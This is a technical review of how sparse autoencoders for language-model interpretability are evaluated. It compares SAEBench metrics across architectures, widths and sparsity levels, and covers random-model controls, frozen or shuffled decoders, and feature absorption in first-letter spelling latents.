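| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explanation score | Comparable | Comparable |

The two dictionaries look equivalent on explanation score alone. BatchTopK reconstructs slightly better as measured by variance explained, but the gap closes at higher L0 when the measure is the language model's loss.

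The team also tested design choices on dictionaries of size 65k trained with 200 million tokens. Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made both the explanation score and loss recovered significantly worse. Using three groups improved loss recovered but made absorption and SCR worse. So even within a single architecture, a researcher who tuned the number of groups by explanation score would choose a different number than one who tuned it by absorption.

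Matryoshka training with five groups took about 50% longer. On chess and Othello models, where researchers know what the model should represent, Bussmann and colleagues found no significant advantage over other architectures, and some disadvantage at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity.

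### Width: better explanations, worse isolation

Increasing dictionary size from 4k to 65k latents generally raised the explanation score and loss recovered in every architecture. Absorption got worse in every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka. In Gemma Scope, the explanation score and loss recovered kept rising up to a million latents, while absorption, SCR and TPP kept getting worse.

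The team hypothesizes that feature splitting occurs, meaning that a wide dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, a narrow dictionary might have a latent for punctuation marks, while a wider one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each of which includes the general punctuation direction in its decoder direction. Representing a comma then takes one active latent instead of two. Bussmann and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary twice as wide represented new concepts. The rest were sparser versions of concepts that the smaller dictionary already had.

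Splitting would raise the explanation score, because "fires on commas" is an easy description to write and to test. But it would lower SCR, because a test that deletes a fixed number of latents to remove punctuation would then remove only part of it.

Most architectures got worse on SCR as width increased, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500. This counts against the simpler explanation that scores fall because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a 65k dictionary than of a 4k one. ReLU was an exception, and splitting alone doesn't explain why it improved between 16k and 65k despite having no nested groups and the lowest scores overall.

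Training length is another possible confound, because the wide dictionaries were trained on no more text than the narrow ones. More training would probably not reduce absorption, though, since absorption increases as training goes on, according to the web article.

Part of the rise in the explanation score may come from the test itself. At a fixed L0, the latents of a wider dictionary fire more rarely, so fewer of the ten random windows contain a firing. Assuming independent firings as before, at an L0 of 80 the judge that always answers "None" would score about 0.47 on a 4k dictionary, 0.64 on a 16k and 0.70 on a 65k. Real firings cluster, so the true differences are smaller, but they still favour wide dictionaries whether or not their latents are clearer.

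In the December 2024 sparse probing results for Gemma-2-2B, wider dictionaries were strictly worse in early layers but not consistently better or worse in later ones.

### L0: no setting suits every measure

A lower L0 often improves the explanation score, while a higher L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be best at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

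RAVEL and TPP scores were best above an L0 of 400, well outside the range that researchers normally use. The team suspects that a dictionary with very few active latents has to merge concepts. If it can use only one latent for a red triangle, it may learn "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", and nobody can edit the colour without also changing the shape. A "red triangle" latent would still be easy to describe, which may be one reason the explanation score and RAVEL move in opposite directions here. But high L0 gave no such advantage on SCR, which closely resembles TPP, and the hypothesis doesn't explain this difference.

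Comparing architectures at a single L0 can mislead. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At low L0, the two behaved similarly, and both did poorly on sparse probing. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK.

### How pooling creates and hides correlations

Because width and L0 affect several measures at once, a correlation across a mixed set of dictionaries may say little about which of two similar dictionaries is better. These six invented dictionaries show the problem for width:

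| Dictionary | Width | Explanation score | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4k | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 4k | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| C | 4k | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| D | 65k | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| E | 65k | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| F | 65k | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Among dictionaries of the same width, the two measures give the same ranking, so Kendall's tau is 1. The six dictionaries form 15 pairs, and the measures agree on the 6 pairs with equal widths and disagree on the 9 with different widths, so tau across all six is (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2. A researcher who pooled the widths would conclude that the explanation score is useless or slightly harmful for predicting SCR, even though the dictionary with the highest explanation score at each width also has the highest SCR score.

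Pooling dictionaries with different L0 can produce a correlation between measures that are unrelated at any given L0. Suppose there are four dictionaries at each of three values of L0, and that the explanation score and TPP have a tau of 0 within each group of four. Suppose also that a sparser dictionary always has a higher explanation score and a lower TPP. Of the 66 pairs of dictionaries, the 18 with equal L0 cancel out, and the two measures rank the other 48 in opposite orders, so the pooled tau is −48/66, or −0.73. This correlation comes entirely from the effect of L0 on both measures, though it could be mistaken for a strong trade-off between clear latents and isolated concepts.

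Actual trends are less regular than this, but the same risk exists in SAEBench. Its plot of scores against width averages over all dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the plot is for studying width, not for ranking architectures, because L0 differs between architectures within that range.

A similar difficulty affects a more recent comparison. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, scored more than 600 dictionaries, including the SAEBench ones, with a different explanation test. The judge reads a latent's description and puts three passages in order of how strongly they activate it. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, so guessing gives about 17%. Averaging their published figures by architecture gives:

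| Architecture | Correct orders |
|---|---|
| P-annealing | 69% |
| BatchTopK | 66% |
| Matryoshka | 65% |
| TopK | 63% |
| ReLU | 61% |
| Gated | 60% |
| JumpReLU | 58% |

Matryoshka and BatchTopK again have nearly the same score. P-annealing ranks first despite its poor reconstruction, but these averages combine results at different values of L0. Zhang and Wang note that their default settings gave Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries a high L0, which could explain why these two rank lowest in the table.

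An average that counts every latent equally also makes the dictionaries look slightly clearer than they would to someone reading their most active latents. Zhang and Wang sorted the latents of each dictionary by their average share of the total activation. The top quarter, which contributes most to the reconstruction, averaged 61.8% on the test, while the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap was wider in Matryoshka dictionaries, where the top quarter averaged 61.6% and the rest averaged 65.6%.

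Agreement between measures also depends on how varied the dictionaries are. Chanin trained four very different dictionaries (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at an L0 of 50 and 100), and the rankings from different measures broadly agreed, with an overall Spearman's rho of 0.44. For four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed only in the number of nested groups, rho was 0.08. Agreement across a large, mixed benchmark may therefore help little in choosing between two close variants.

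### Similar loss, different latents

Two dictionaries with the same architecture, width and L0 can reconstruct about equally well and still differ on other measures. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found such a case by changing only the training objective.

The squared error in the standard loss penalizes all errors of the same size equally, even those that don't affect the language model's predictions. End-to-end training adds a KL divergence term, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Training with this term requires running the model's remaining layers and passing gradients back through them, which roughly quadruples the compute.

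Karvonen tested a cheaper schedule, with standard training for 475 million tokens followed by 25 million with both terms. The combined loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\right)$$

with $\alpha$ reset on every batch so that the two terms had equal size. On 65k TopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training on prediction loss at an L0 of 40, 80 and 160, though not at 20. Across the experiments, such fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the extra loss that the reconstruction causes.

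On SAEBench, however, the dictionaries with full end-to-end training did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Karvonen suggests that they may have learned fundamentally different latents that serve the model's predictions equally well. Another suggested cause is the order of the data. End-to-end training has to process whole passages, so neighbouring, related tokens end up in the same batch, whereas standard training normally shuffles them. But in this comparison all the dictionaries were trained on the data in the same unshuffled order, so the order alone can't explain the gap, though it could still matter in combination with the new loss term.

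Karvonen also fine-tuned existing SAEBench dictionaries for 15 million tokens, with results that depended on the architecture:

| Architecture | Better after fine-tuning | Worse after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR |
| TopK (smaller, less consistent changes) | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

Prediction loss improved substantially in both. ReLU dictionaries changed more, perhaps because their penalty shrinks latent values towards zero, which leaves more for fine-tuning to correct.

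Karvonen raises the possibility that the end-to-end latents score low because they are more faithful to the model's computation, which may be entangled, while the benchmark's tests favor less entangled latents. The low scores therefore don't prove that the end-to-end latents are worse. The experiment does show that prediction loss can't substitute for the other measures, even when architecture, width and L0 are held fixed.

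### Why SAEBench has no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues reject a combined score because the weights would be arbitrary and because people use dictionaries for different things. Someone who wants to remove gender information from a classifier needs a few latents that contain all of it, and may not care much about reconstruction. Reconstruction matters a great deal to someone tracing how a model computes an answer, because whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation.

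The measures also cover different parts of a dictionary. The explanation score samples from all the latents that fire, whereas sparse probing, SCR and TPP need labelled concepts and so test only a small fraction of those latents.

The figures for Matryoshka and BatchTopK at an L0 of 40 show how much a combined score would depend on its weights and scales. Matryoshka explains 0.70 of the variance and BatchTopK 0.72. Their absorption scores, reversed so that higher is better, are 0.95 and 0.51. In a weighted average of these raw numbers, BatchTopK wins only if variance explained gets more than about 96% of the weight. If each measure is first rescaled so that the worse dictionary gets 0 and the better one gets 1, a common way to make different units comparable, BatchTopK wins as soon as variance explained gets more than half the weight. This rescaling makes the two-point difference in variance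 explained, which has little effect on the raw average, count as much as the tenfold difference in absorption.

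## Random and shuffled controls: high explanation scores without learned features

All the dictionaries compared so far were fully trained, on trained language models. Control experiments replace some of that learning with random numbers. If a measure hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what was removed. Researchers have done this to the language model, to parts of the dictionary during training, and to the decoder of a finished dictionary. The explanation score stayed high in several of these experiments but fell clearly when the dictionary's encoder was random.

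### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries, and an L0 of 32. The team compared five versions of each model, which differed in their weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

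- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step-0:** the weights that Pythia's developers saved before training began.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings and the matrix that produces its final predictions.
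- **Control:** the trained model, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector instead of its embedding. Two occurrences of "record" then have nothing in common.

The team scored 100 randomly chosen latents per dictionary, mainly by fuzzing. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them. Scores are AUC values, so guessing gives 0.5.

On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection results were similar. The random versions scored lower than the trained model at the smallest model sizes, and the gap narrowed as size increased. The gap at small sizes is consistent with a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

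Reconstruction also distinguished poorly between the trained and random models. Variance explained was broadly similar for both, and often far lower for the control. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random model predicts the next token badly whether it receives the original or reconstructed activations.

Heap and colleagues also trained some very small dictionaries on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as the activation has entries and an L0 of 4. These reconstructed activations clearly worse than the full-size dictionaries did, but their fuzzing scores were similar.

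### What there is to explain in a random network

Many latents from random models respond to just one word. For example, a latent in layer 16 of a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B fires on "record" and almost nothing else. Its description is about the word "record", and its AUC is 0.969.

This is possible because a random network still treats the same token in much the same way each time. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If a random layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, the result is

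$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The sparse list $z$ is unchanged, and only the directions are new. A dictionary can learn the directions in $WD$ much as it would have learned those in $D$.

Real layers are not linear, so the team also ran toy data through a small random network with a ReLU. The outputs had fairly sparse reconstructions even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, so random networks may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. Preservation seems the more likely cause of the explanation scores, because structure that a network creates from noise has no connection to the text, so no description could predict it. The control supports this, since it removes the link between tokens and vectors and its scores fall to chance.

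To measure what the scores miss, Heap and colleagues propose the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "record" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight surnames has an entropy of $\log 8$. The published values all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that the team rescaled them. The team uses entropy as a rough proxy for abstractness, reasoning that an abstract concept can appear in many different words.

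In trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers. In random models it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. The team plots these averages without tabulating them, but it also published two randomly sampled latents per layer for Pythia-6.9B. Averaging those gives a rough idea of the sizes:

| Version | Fuzzing AUC, layers 0–16 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
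|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Each row covers only ten latents, too few to tell whether the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 is real. The difference in entropy at layers 12 and 16 is much larger.

Entropy alone can't identify good latents, because the control's latents have high entropy but are meaningless. Combining entropy with the score is more useful. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores, but the trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores. For example, one in layer 20 that fires on parts of surnames had an entropy of 0.639 and an AUC of 0.900.

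The score for the "record" latent is arguably correct, since the latent fires on "record" and the description predicts this.

A high explanation score doesn't show that the language model learned anything, and Heap and colleagues claim only that. They don't say that dictionaries for trained models capture nothing extra.

Some high scores are harder to defend. In layer 12 of the same re-randomised model, a latent fires on the token "hand", and three of its five published examples are the phrase "on the other hand". Its description is about body parts and things held in the hand, yet its AUC is 0.917. Another latent in that layer has "undaunted", "vaunted", "headhunted" and "haunted" among its top examples, but its description is about the token "ol" and its AUC is 0.926. That description may fit weaker activations outside the published examples, but it misses the strongest ones.

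### SAEBench's replication

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16k latents on the finished model and on its Step-0 version, using 100 million tokens for each. Their explanation score uses detection instead of fuzzing, which may account for some of the difference in results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanation score | Slightly higher for the trained model |
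| Sparse probing | Clearly higher for the trained model |
| SCR | Clearly higher for the trained model |
| TPP | Higher for the random model |

The small gap in explanation scores may matter more than it appears to, because the usable part of the scale starts at about 0.71. Both sets of dictionaries also scored far above a baseline that treats the entries of the residual stream as latents. So even in a random model, the score reflects that a dictionary has found simpler units than the raw entries.

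Part of the probing gap comes from the language models themselves, since a probe on the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. The probe can reach 84% on the random model because a classifier can often recognise a profession or a language from the vocabulary alone, without any learned processing. But the random model's dictionaries did about as well as single residual-stream entries or worse, which suggests that they added little.

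Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary instead. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions start at random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
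- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The encoder again trains normally.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's rows stay random. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The paper's summary says that the baselines "match" full training, at 0.87 against 0.90 on explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. These figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show:

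| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | **0.692** | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | **0.728** |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline in the table matches full training on every metric. The 0.69 on probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does much worse on RAVEL than full training. The 0.73 on RAVEL comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse on probing, especially with five latents. The summary doesn't specify which baseline scored 0.87 on explanation, but the results section gives 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen BatchTopK dictionary.

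The Frozen Decoder also used some information from the data. Its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tended to lie along directions in which the activations vary a lot. With directions drawn uniformly, the Frozen Decoder explained 43% of the variance instead of 57%.

The team repeated the training with three seeds across two architectures and three combinations of model and layer. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

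RAVEL also separates dictionaries poorly at the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama explained 0% of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, against 0.527 for full training. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on cause and close to 1 on isolation, for an average of about 0.5. Editing the entity's own token probably has little effect at these layers because the model has already moved the facts about the entity to later tokens. A baseline that matches full training under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of either dictionary's quality.

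### Explanation scores of the frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used their own version of detection. GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents from up to 15 strongly activating passages, then used the description to sort 100 new passages by whether they activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88, which is 76% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and the trained dictionary scored 0.90, which is 80% of the way.

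Both figures come from single runs. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference of 0.02 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.04.

The Frozen Encoder did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Even if all of those had perfect scores and all the others scored exactly 0.7, the mean would be

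$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

The Frozen Encoder therefore scores at least 0.11 below full training. The explanation score can distinguish a random encoder from a trained one, although some of the random latents still looked interpretable. The paper's examples of interpretable latents from frozen dictionaries include latents for time expressions about future events and for words describing kindness and other positive traits.

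### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen latent is too close to its random start to represent a real feature. Random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The team calculates that the chance of any of the 73,728 latents starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. The decoder therefore can't point exactly along a feature chosen in advance.

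It can still learn a good deal, however. A decoder direction $d$ at the limit of the constraint has the form

$$d = \tau r + \sqrt{1 - \tau^2}\, u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction, $\tau$ is the minimum cosine similarity, and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$. With $\tau = 0.8$, the learned part has length 0.6, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. The constraint allows an angle of 37 degrees, which is hard to describe as a tiny adjustment.

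The team also tried stricter limits on the BatchTopK dictionary. The second column here follows from the formula, and the others are the paper's results:

| Minimum similarity $\tau$ | Length of learned part | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

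Probing and RAVEL scores fall only slightly as the limit tightens, which supports the team's view that these measures depend little on the decoder's directions. But even at 0.95, the learned part is about 15 times as large as a typical chance overlap. The encoder also learns freely throughout, and it alone determines when a latent fires. High explanation scores from a soft-frozen dictionary are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary can score well without learning anything.

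### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that a dictionary has found the true features. They generated 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

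In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Differences in how often features are active help explain how a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. The probability of a feature being active ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activations.

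Rarity only partly explains the poor recovery. When every feature was equally common, the same three architectures still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. The team suggests that TopK's strict limit on each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK dictionaries were again competitive with trained ones.

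The team argues that realistic data would only make recovery harder, since real features are correlated. But its artificial data has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a much higher ratio than the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions of the main Gemma dictionaries, so the recovery rates may not transfer to real models. The experiment also doesn't test the explanation score directly, because artificial activations come with no text to describe.

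### Shuffling a trained decoder

Chanin changed a dictionary after training, which makes the result easier to interpret. He took the Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, and left the encoder unchanged. After the shuffle, a latent that fires on dates might add the direction that belonged to a latent for Python code.

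He compared it with the original and with the random dictionary described earlier, whose threshold gives it almost the same L0 (124.5 against 124.7). All three dictionaries went through the same reduced evaluation, with three runs each:

| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random, matched L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
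| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not change the explanation score or either probing measure. On RAVEL, the shuffled dictionary did no better than the random one. Both scored well below 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, probably because RAVEL feeds the decoded vector to the model without adding back the reconstruction error. A bad decoder therefore damages attributes that the edit should preserve.

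The random dictionary's low explanation score is compatible with the results on random language models. Heap and colleagues trained their dictionaries, so the encoders could learn to respond to particular tokens, whereas the encoder in Chanin's random dictionary was never trained.

### Why no change to the decoder can move the score

The score stays at 0.790 because the scoring program uses only the latents' values from the dictionary. Let $h_i(x)$ be the value of latent $i$ on activation $x$. A standard SAE computes this value with its encoder alone. The program uses these values to skip dead latents, choose windows, bracket tokens for the explainer and check the judge's answers.

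The score of latent $i$ is therefore some function $g$ of the text, the latent's values on that text, and the random choices $r$ made by the program and the two language models. For a sample of $n$ latents, the dictionary's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(\text{text},\, h_i(x_1), \dots, h_i(x_T),\, r\big)$$

This expression does not include the decoder weights $W_D$ or offsets $b_D$, so replacing them leaves every $h_i(x)$ unchanged, and $S$ is also unchanged if the random choices are the same. With new random choices, a single run may give a slightly different score, but the expected score is the same.

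This holds for any replacement, including an all-zero decoder. Such a dictionary would produce the same vector for every token and explain none of the variance, yet its expected explanation score would equal the original's. The same argument applies to fuzzing and simulation, which also compare a description with the latent's activations.

The proof applies to changes made to the decoder after training. During training, the decoder affects what the encoder learns, so freezing it could have lowered the explanation score. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's score of 0.88 is therefore an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the proof. Some designs, such as Matching Pursuit SAEs, use the decoder directions to compute the latent values, so changing the decoder can change when latents fire.

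A shuffled dictionary would reconstruct so poorly that nobody would use one by accident. In normal training the encoder and decoder develop together, so dictionaries with clear firing patterns may often have good decoder directions too. The explanation score can then predict how well a dictionary works for editing, but only to the extent that training has linked the encoder and decoder.

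## Absorption: latents that are easy to describe but miss cases

The explanation score depends only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change it. Some firing errors also have little effect on the score. In absorption, for example, a latent matches its description nearly everywhere it fires but doesn't fire on some of the text the description covers.

### A "starts with S" latent that skips "short"

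In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption through spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line for a new word, and recorded the activation at that word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They then picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction.

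In the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, this procedure finds latent 6510 for the letter S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its firings that are on S-words) and recall (the share of S-words on which it fires), is 0.81. In one prompt with a series of S-words, latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired on that word instead.

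Latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this component. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Deleting latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

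### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The paper proves the point for two concepts. As in the Matryoshka example, the activation is $s + t$ on "short", and it is $s$ alone on other S-words. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S latent | $s - \delta t$ | $s$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| "short" latent | $t$ | $t + \delta s$ | 1 |

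The reconstruction of "short" is $(1-\delta)s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$, which is exactly right for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty depends on $\delta$. If "short" has probability $p_{11}$ and the other S-words together have probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of the two latent values is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, where the S latent does not activate on "short".

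The proof lets the decoder direction of the "short" latent be longer than one, which standard training forbids. With its length fixed at one, the "short" latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, and the sum falls only to about 0.27, so the incentive is smaller but remains. TopK dictionaries have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ places for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

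Chanin and colleagues also trained small dictionaries on artificial activations with four known features. When the features fired independently, the dictionary learned all four perfectly. They then made one feature fire only when another did, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. Absorption appeared only in that pair, which is good evidence that the hierarchy causes it.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific feature was present, and stopped firing once the general feature was weak enough. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs with both.

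### How often it happens

The main experiments used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with 16k and 65k latents. The team also trained standard dictionaries on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK dictionaries on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested.

To measure the absorption rate, the researchers first found the main latent or latents for each letter. A letter can have several because of feature splitting. For example, one dictionary has separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which is harmless if the researcher finds both. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if another latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and deleting that latent affected the model's answer more than deleting any other,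 by a margin of at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

The paper plots the rates but doesn't tabulate them. They were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, varied a lot between letters, and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

These criteria probably undercount absorption, because they leave out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction.

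L0 affects which kind of error a latent makes. The first-letter latents had high precision but low recall at a low L0, and high recall but low precision at a high L0. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, though the best value also depended on the letter. No dictionary performed as well as the probes.

Missed words also affect editing. The team tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. With the best dictionaries, the average change was substantial, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

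### SAEBench's formula on one token

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the deletion test with a calculation that also covers partial and shared absorption. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, $a_i$ the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction, so that $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ is the amount of the letter's direction that the latent contributes. The absorption score of a token is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

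where "main" is the set of main latents for the letter and "abs" is the set of other latents with a positive contribution. The formula applies only if the probe classifies the token correctly and the main latents contribute less of the direction than the activation contains. Otherwise the token scores 0.

Suppose the activation for "short" contains 8.0 units of the S direction, and four latents are active (all these values are invented):

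| Latent | Value $a_i$ | $d_i \cdot p$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" (main) | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| "short" | 40 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| Words for size | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Adjectives | 5 | −0.04 | −0.2 (ignored) |

The main latent contributes 0.9, which is less than 8.0, so the formula applies. The score is 6.3/(6.3 + 0.9), or 0.875. The benchmark averages these scores over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

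SAEBench's published settings do not require a minimum similarity or contribution, so accidental overlaps also count. If the main latent supplies 7.8 of the 8.0 units on a word and a few unrelated latents happen to add 0.6, the word scores 0.6/8.4, or 0.07, although nobody looking at the latents would call this absorption. If the main latent supplied the full 8.0, the score would be 0. Small differences in this measure may therefore reflect chance overlaps, though these can hardly explain a gap as large as the one between Matryoshka and BatchTopK.

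### The limits of a spelling test

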